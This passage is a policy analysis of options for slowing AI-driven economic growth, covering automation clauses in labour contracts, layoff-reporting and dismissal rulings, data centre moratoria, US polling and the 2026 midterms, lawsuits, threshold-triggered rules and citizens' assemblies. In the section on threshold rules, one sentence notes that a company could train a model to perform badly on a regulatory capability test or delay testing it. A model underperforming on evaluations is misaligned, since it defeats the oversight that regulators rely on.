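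It is too early to measure how much the agreement has slowed automation, and the previous contract already restricted full automation. In a 2021 study, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The ban may therefore do little economic harm today, but the harm could grow quickly if robots improved before the contract expires in September 2030.

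West Coast dockworkers made a different bargain in 1960. Their union accepted new machinery, and in return employers gave existing workers part of the gain by paying about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Later contracts also allowed automation, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have highly automated terminals.

In 2023, Las Vegas hotel workers won contracts that pay them $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. A worker with ten years' service would get $20,000, which an employer would recover in six months if the machine saved $40,000 a year. A payment of that size helps the worker but would stop few employers from automating.

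Unions can get such terms only for the workers they represent, who make up about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States. Dockworkers are also unusually powerful because a short strike can stop a large share of the country's trade. Freelance translators and illustrators have no comparable way to make their clients negotiate.

### Notice, dismissals and consent

American law does not forbid employers from replacing workers with AI. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a box to its notice form for employers to tick if automation contributed to the layoffs. In roughly the first year, none of the about 160 employers that filed notices ticked it. Employers may have had other reasons for the layoffs, or may have preferred not to disclose that automation contributed.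 A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the federal government every quarter, but it would also rely on employers to report the cause accurately.

Reporting rules don't slow automation directly. They could provide the figures for a tax or restriction that begins when job losses from automation reach a certain level, but employers would then have an even stronger reason to attribute the losses to something else.

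Chinese tribunals have gone further. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had dismissed a map data collector after AI took over his work. Chinese law allows dismissal if a major change in circumstances makes a contract impossible to carry out. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and did not count as such a change. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about a quality supervisor who lost his job after refusing a lower post with a 40% pay cut.

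These rulings make automation more expensive but do not ban it. A Chinese employer normally owes a dismissed worker a month's pay for each year of service, and twice as much if the dismissal is unlawful, so someone with ten years' service would receive twenty months' pay instead of ten. If AI did the job for 5% of the wage, the employer would recover the whole payment in about 21 months. The worker can ask for the job back instead, which is a stronger protection. But the same law permits collective layoffs for major technological innovation, provided the employer first tries to change the workers' contracts and consults them. The rulings may therefore protect individual workers better than whole departments.

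Employers could get round even a complete ban on dismissals, as they could a levy on layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. About 2% of American employees quit each month. At that rate, a firm that stopped hiring could halve its staff in less than three years without dismissing anyone, though fewer people would resign if jobs became scarce. The ban would protect people who already had jobs, but much of the harm would fall on young people looking for their first job.

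Some workers want the right to keep machines out of their workplaces. In January 2026, Hyundai's union in South Korea declared that no humanoid robots would enter the company's plants without an agreement. Hyundai plans to start using the robots in 2028 at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no say.

German law gives workers a weaker right. An employer must inform the elected works council about planned technology and negotiate compensation if many people will lose their jobs as a result, but the council cannot veto the investment. Worker influence need not reduce investment. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in 2021 that German companies with worker representatives on their boards invested more in equipment than similar companies without them.

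A true veto could slow automation more, but workers would often gain more by selling their consent than by withholding it. In the earlier example, AI does a $40 task for $2, saving $38. An employer could pay the worker $30 of that and still gain. The West Coast dockworkers' fund worked in a similar way. So a consent rule might do more to share the gains than to slow growth, unless workers valued the work itself or negotiations took a long time.

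### Local grievances and the pace of AI

Local moratoria are popular and fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a company is building a data centre. But residents who want a moratorium mostly cite electricity bills, water and other costs, Hunter reports. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power supply, recycling its cooling water and building farther from houses, and still train and run as much AI as before.

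New York's order follows the same logic. Its study will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, but not unemployment or the dangers of advanced AI. In Texas, Abbott now says data centre companies must first get local communities' approval, according to Fortune (2026). That would give residents a say over land and power but not over how quickly AI changes the labour market, because the data centre in their town might serve customers anywhere in the world.

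The restrictions are also an imprecise way of controlling AI. A 50-megawatt threshold covers data centres that stream films as well as those that train AI, and a developer can avoid it by building two smaller sites. The federal bill is more precise because it treats connected sites under common control as one, and its criteria include the dense power supply and liquid cooling typical of AI chips. A government that wanted to slow AI could use those definitions in a cap on computing power. It would also have to decide which harm the restriction was meant to prevent, since a limit that protects a town's water supply may be much looser or stricter than the one needed to protect its residents' jobs.

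## Whether voters want a slowdown and governments could deliver one in time

Critics of rapid growth say that nobody asked the public, while defenders say that people choose AI every day and that elected governments have let it spread. Which side is right depends largely on what voters want and whether they could get it. The critics would have a strong case if most voters wanted a slowdown and had no way to bring one about, but the defenders would have the stronger case if voters did not much care, or stopped wanting a slowdown once they heard what they would have to give up. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

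### Polls on the pace of AI

The best recent poll is *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In late September, they asked 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the pace of AI development in the United States. Of these, 64% said it was too fast, 8% said it was too slow and roughly a quarter said it was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

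Other polls have found much the same. *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, in The Irish Times, cites a March poll in which 60% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of 1,502 registered voters polled in September said AI was moving too quickly. That poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

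There is less evidence from other countries, and most of it is about regulation, which would not necessarily cause a slowdown. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found the most support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States, and the least, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. High support in China might help it reach an agreement with the United States, but Chinese leaders do not have to win elections.

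### What people choose when a slowdown has a cost

When a poll asks only a general question about pace, people can ask for a slowdown without giving anything up. Some polls make them consider a trade-off. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey, and Balara (2025) reports one by Fox News. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz) describes a poll by the firm Change Research. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation.

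| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or looser rules | Majority for stricter rules |
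| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI safeguards | 38% to 47% |

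Most Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development in return for safety rules, but far fewer want a ban when they can choose rules instead. In the last two rows, support for the same ban fell by 19 points when the alternative improved. The institute recruited its sample from people who sign up for online surveys, so its exact percentages are less reliable than AP-NORC's, but this affects comparisons within the survey less.

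The institute also found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is weaker evidence than the forced choices, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one mentions no downside to waiting.

Competition with China matters to voters, but less than politicians often suppose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it important, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead, while 36% thought China was, although every model at the frontier since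 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's measure. People who believe their country is behind may be less willing to slow down than they would be if they knew it was ahead.

None of these polls covered the largest cost of slowing explosive growth, which is lost income (23% of it for a one-year delay at 30% growth, as calculated earlier). Some voters might refuse to give up that income. Others might not expect to receive it, since 70% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that a majority nonetheless seems optimistic about AI's overall effect, and that answers depend on how a survey frames the question. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, but little evidence of whether they would give up a large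 rise in income.

### How much voters care

In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that only 3% of 1,952 registered voters polled in late October considered data centres the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th of 15. OpenAI paid for that poll, and its interests are opposite to those of Bores's organisation, so the agreement between the two polls makes the low ranking more believable.

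Exit polls in the November midterm elections seem to show something different. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In an Associated Press survey, about a quarter called AI data centres crucial.

Lundry explains much of the difference with an experiment in the OpenAI-funded poll. Half the sample was asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half was first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Even the 56% in NBC's poll was well below the 89% who gave the cost of living as a factor.

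Politicians may lose few votes by ignoring a wish that most voters hold weakly. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but many of them evidently saw no better alternative.

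### When a backlash might begin

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), Hall predicted that a real backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public blamed AI. By a backlash he means demands for specific, punitive policies rather than a low opinion of the technology. In that case, he would expect calls to ban AI from whole sectors and to require workers' consent before automation.

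Hall admits the two-point figure is arbitrary. He bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Trump would have lost the 2024 election if his share had been two points lower. But the estimates come from ordinary downturns, in which output falls as unemployment rises, and they may not hold in a boom. Hall expects the anger to spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and people like themselves.

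A two-point rise from November's 4.0% would take unemployment to 6%. It might not rise that far even if AI displaced many workers, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. A backlash could therefore begin while the official rate was still low.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

By Lundry's count, voters decided 47 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. The median winning share was 77%. Other counts differ slightly. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relies on figures CNBC gathered. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

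Candidates who opposed data centres did well too. Democrats who took tough positions on them ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three winners have promised moratoria on new construction (Mansoor, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, 2026). Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

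Opposition to data centres seems to stem more from concerns about electricity bills and location than from a wish to slow AI. In the OpenAI-funded poll, the leading worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, against 15% for harms from AI. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Voters who wanted to slow AI would have little reason to object more to a data centre in their own town than to one elsewhere.

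The results do support the complaint about consent. In the OpenAI-funded poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who named the data centres themselves. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four council-approved rezonings with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

They also weaken one of Hall's claims. He wrote in May that there was no backlash yet, partly because opposition to data centres might be ordinary resistance to building near people's homes. That explanation fits the New Jersey poll. But by November, with unemployment at 4%, voters were demanding bans and removing officials, so a damaging backlash against AI companies can evidently start without mass job losses.

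### Company money and governments in a hurry

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the midterms. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions of dollars on races around the country. Ruddock says the spending achieved little, and Chow (2026) agrees in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The industry may have more influence over the drafting of bills than over elections, because few voters follow the drafting. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that huge investments in computing have given technology companies a stronger incentive to capture their regulators.

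Many governments have their own reasons to move quickly on AI. If AI raises productivity, countries that adopt it sooner benefit sooner, which appeals to governments with slow-growing economies. Rachel Reeves, Britain's finance minister, has said she wants the fastest AI adoption in the G7 group of rich democracies, while admitting there will be "bumps in the road". Trump's main argument for speed is that China would otherwise gain an advantage. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that more moratoria could threaten AI investment and stock market gains.

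Explosive growth would strengthen these motives. A government that expected 30% growth could promise tax cuts, pensions and a larger army all at once. It would accept a slowdown only if it expected voters to punish it severely for refusing, and so far voters have given AI a low priority.

### Two lawsuits and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Most of the experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI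 & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

American antitrust law allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict all of them. AI companies can therefore call for regulation with fairly little legal risk, but a private agreement to release fewer models would be risky even if it made the public safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. AI companies that want to slow down together probably need a law requiring it.

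By contrast, the other suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. Non-profits including Public Citizen filed it in San Francisco in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from company leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A court order could take effect much faster than a new law, but it would leave the decision to a judge, which is a poor answer to the complaint that a handful of people are deciding for everyone.

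Both suits are at an early stage, and neither has yet restricted what the companies do.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal, and none of its four subjects is a limit on growth. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Binding rules in Britain may therefore have to wait for the negotiations.

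### How long laws take

Suppose voters wanted a slowdown and elected people who agreed. The table shows how long some major measures took and how large an economy with a starting size of 1 would have become in that time.

| Measure | Start and end | Time | Size at 2% growth | Size at 30% growth | Size at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic relief | National emergency to first payments, March–April 2020 | 1 month | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
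| EU AI Act | Proposal to first bans in force, April 2021–February 2025 | 3.8 years | 1.08 | 2.7 | 14 |
| US permits for acid rain pollution | Proposal to first limits, June 1989–January 1995 | 5.5 years | 1.12 | 4.2 | 45 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Proposal to enforcement, January 2012–May 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.13 | 5.2 | 79 |

The acid rain scheme is the closest precedent for tradable permits for computing power. It covered a few hundred power stations whose owners could not move them abroad, and it still took more than five years to put in place.

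Pandemic relief shows that a legislature can act within weeks, but it was unusually easy to agree on because it gave money to most households, whereas a cap on computing power would have powerful opponents. Governments also imposed severe restrictions within days in March 2020, mostly using emergency powers that legislatures had granted long before.

Fixed terms of office cause further delay. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills until he leaves office in January 2029. Between the midterms and that date, an economy growing by 30% a year would become almost 80% larger, and one growing by 100% a year would become more than four and a half times as large. Stanciuc reports that the moratorium Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants in Texas would end once legislators had dealt with matters such as data centres' use of water and electricity. They have until their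 session closes in mid-2027 to do so, and the next regular session begins in 2029.

Executives have acted faster than legislatures. New York's moratorium began with an order from the governor when the legislature had not yet sent her its own bill. That speed is useful, but it shifts power towards the executive in the way Scheuerman feared.

### Rules that take effect at a threshold

Legislators could save time by passing a rule now that takes effect only if some indicator crosses a set level. The United States has done this with unemployment insurance since 1970. When unemployment in a state reaches a certain rate, people there can claim benefits for longer without a new law.

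Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, designs such a rule for AI. He would add up three measures of trouble in the labour market:

index = *U* + *P* + 2 × (*i* − *w*) × *E*

*U* is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 without a job, and *P* is roughly the percentage of workers who want more hours. *i* is inflation, *w* is wage growth, and *E* is the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job. Mills puts the index at 22 in normal times and estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. A tax on company shares would begin if the index stayed above 37 for six months and end once the index fell to a lower level, such as 33. The gap between the two levels would keep the tax from switching on and off repeatedly.

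His tax would raise money for people who had lost income, but at under 2% of share value a year, it would not slow growth much. The same index could instead trigger a cap on computing power or a much higher tax on new machines. Rules of this kind have four main weaknesses.

**Late data.** If officials waited six months to confirm that the index was high enough, output would meanwhile rise by 14% in an economy growing by 30% a year, and by 41% in one growing by 100%. Unemployment is also a late sign of acceleration, because companies must first build AI systems and employers must install them. A growth threshold might be crossed sooner, but the first estimates of growth are unreliable. With a threshold of 4%, the original estimate for the third quarter of 2026 (3.4%) would have fallen short, while the revised one (4.3%) would have crossed it. Quarterly figures can also give false alarms. In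 the third quarter of 2020, American output grew at an annual rate of about 35%, only because businesses were reopening after the lockdowns. Growth over a full year would be a safer measure, but officials would have to wait longer for it.

A threshold for AI capability would give the earliest warning. For example, a limit on research computing could take effect when AI systems can do most of an AI researcher's work. Regulators would have to test the systems that companies use internally, because a company might use such a system to speed up its own research for months before selling it.

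Hall points out that nobody can yet measure precisely how many jobs AI has eliminated. Employers have little reason to help, and those that filed layoff notices in New York did not report automation even when the form included a question about it. A rule based on total unemployment would avoid disputes over whether AI caused the job losses, but it would also restrict AI in an ordinary recession, when the economy most needs investment.

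One solution is to require two conditions at once, such as a two-point rise in unemployment over a year in which output grew by more than 4%. Mass automation would set off this rule, but the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020 would not have, because output fell, as it normally does when unemployment jumps.

Mills's index has the opposite problem in a boom. Suppose 40% of people aged 25 to 54 had no job and another 5% of workers wanted more hours. If AI made goods so cheap that prices fell by 10% a year while the remaining workers' pay rose by 3%, the index would be

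40 + 5 + 2 × (−10 − 3) × 0.6 = 29.4

The tax would never take effect, even though twice as many people as normal were out of work, because the wage term, which is meant to detect hardship, would offset the rise in unemployment in the index. An index for explosive growth would have to leave out wages or count each problem separately.

A company could train a model to do badly on the test that counts, or delay testing it. Governments may also be tempted to manipulate data. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and Mills accepts that the bureau's data could become politicised. He suggests checking the data against other public and private sources.

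A legislature can repeal its own rule as soon as the rule begins to hurt people. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut the fees Medicare pays doctors if spending grew too fast. After one cut, in 2002, Congress overrode the formula 17 times before abolishing it in 2015. A rule that restricted AI would face similar pressure from companies and their customers. A rule that paid people money might last longer, since repealing it would anger the people who received it. A cap on AI that also funded a dividend would therefore have some defenders.

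### How the public could decide on speed

Only elections let voters remove the people in charge, but each election settles many issues at once. The midterms were mostly about the cost of living, so nobody could tell from the results whether voters wanted AI research to slow down or only wanted lower electricity bills.

A referendum can ask about speed alone, but the answer depends heavily on the options. Going by the AI Policy Institute's figures, a ban on more powerful AI would easily beat no regulation but lose badly to mandatory standards. Whoever wrote the ballot paper could therefore decide the result. Listing all three options and letting people rank them would avoid this. There was a similar effect in the local votes in November. Restriction won an average of 81% on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centres in their area, but only 51% in votes on procedures that did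 not mention data centres. The United States also has no procedure for a national referendum.

Citizens' assemblies give randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and argue before they decide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would like assemblies in every country, feeding into a global one, but doubts there is time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes three stages that run at different speeds. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and produce a draft within months. Groups would then debate and revise the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and could replace anything agreed earlier.

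The first stage is fast because AI companies already have about a billion users each. But those companies would be running a consultation about their own future. Landemore accepts that its results would have limited legitimacy, and cites an investigation which found that the values reflected in AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. In her plan, the later stages correct these faults, but if growth were explosive, the first draft might be the only one ready in time.

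Consulting the public does not necessarily give it any power. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish consultation from power with a scale they call the Democracy Levels. The examples below apply this scale to a limit on new computing power.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The government sets the limit alone |
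| 1 | Advises | An assembly recommends a limit, which the government may ignore |
| 2 | Writes a decision that stands unless the authorities use a set procedure to amend or veto it | An assembly's limit becomes law unless the legislature rejects it within 60 days |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | A referendum sets the limit |
| 4 | Makes a binding decision, and starts automatically | Unemployment passes 7%, and a referendum must follow |
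| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | Public bodies choose the threshold and the type of vote |

Opinion polls and advisory ballots are at level 1, however large the majority. Most experiments by AI companies are also at level 1, including one in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the participants represent the public and understand the issue, whether the authorities can bind themselves, and whether people trust the result. A binding vote by badly informed people could commit a country to a mistake. By these standards, a rushed referendum on AI might be worse than an assembly that only gave advice.

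Level 4 suits explosive growth best, because the public could decide what to do without waiting for the authorities to agree that there was a problem. Unlike automatic taxes and caps, it also doesn't commit people to a response they chose before they knew the circumstances. But the vote takes time. If a standing assembly had already studied the subject and a referendum took three months to organise, output would grow by about 7% in the meantime at 30% a year, and by 19% at 100%. Ireland took eighteen months to get from the first meeting of its assembly to the referendum. A temporary limit that began at the same threshold and expired on the day of the vote would keep the choice open until then.
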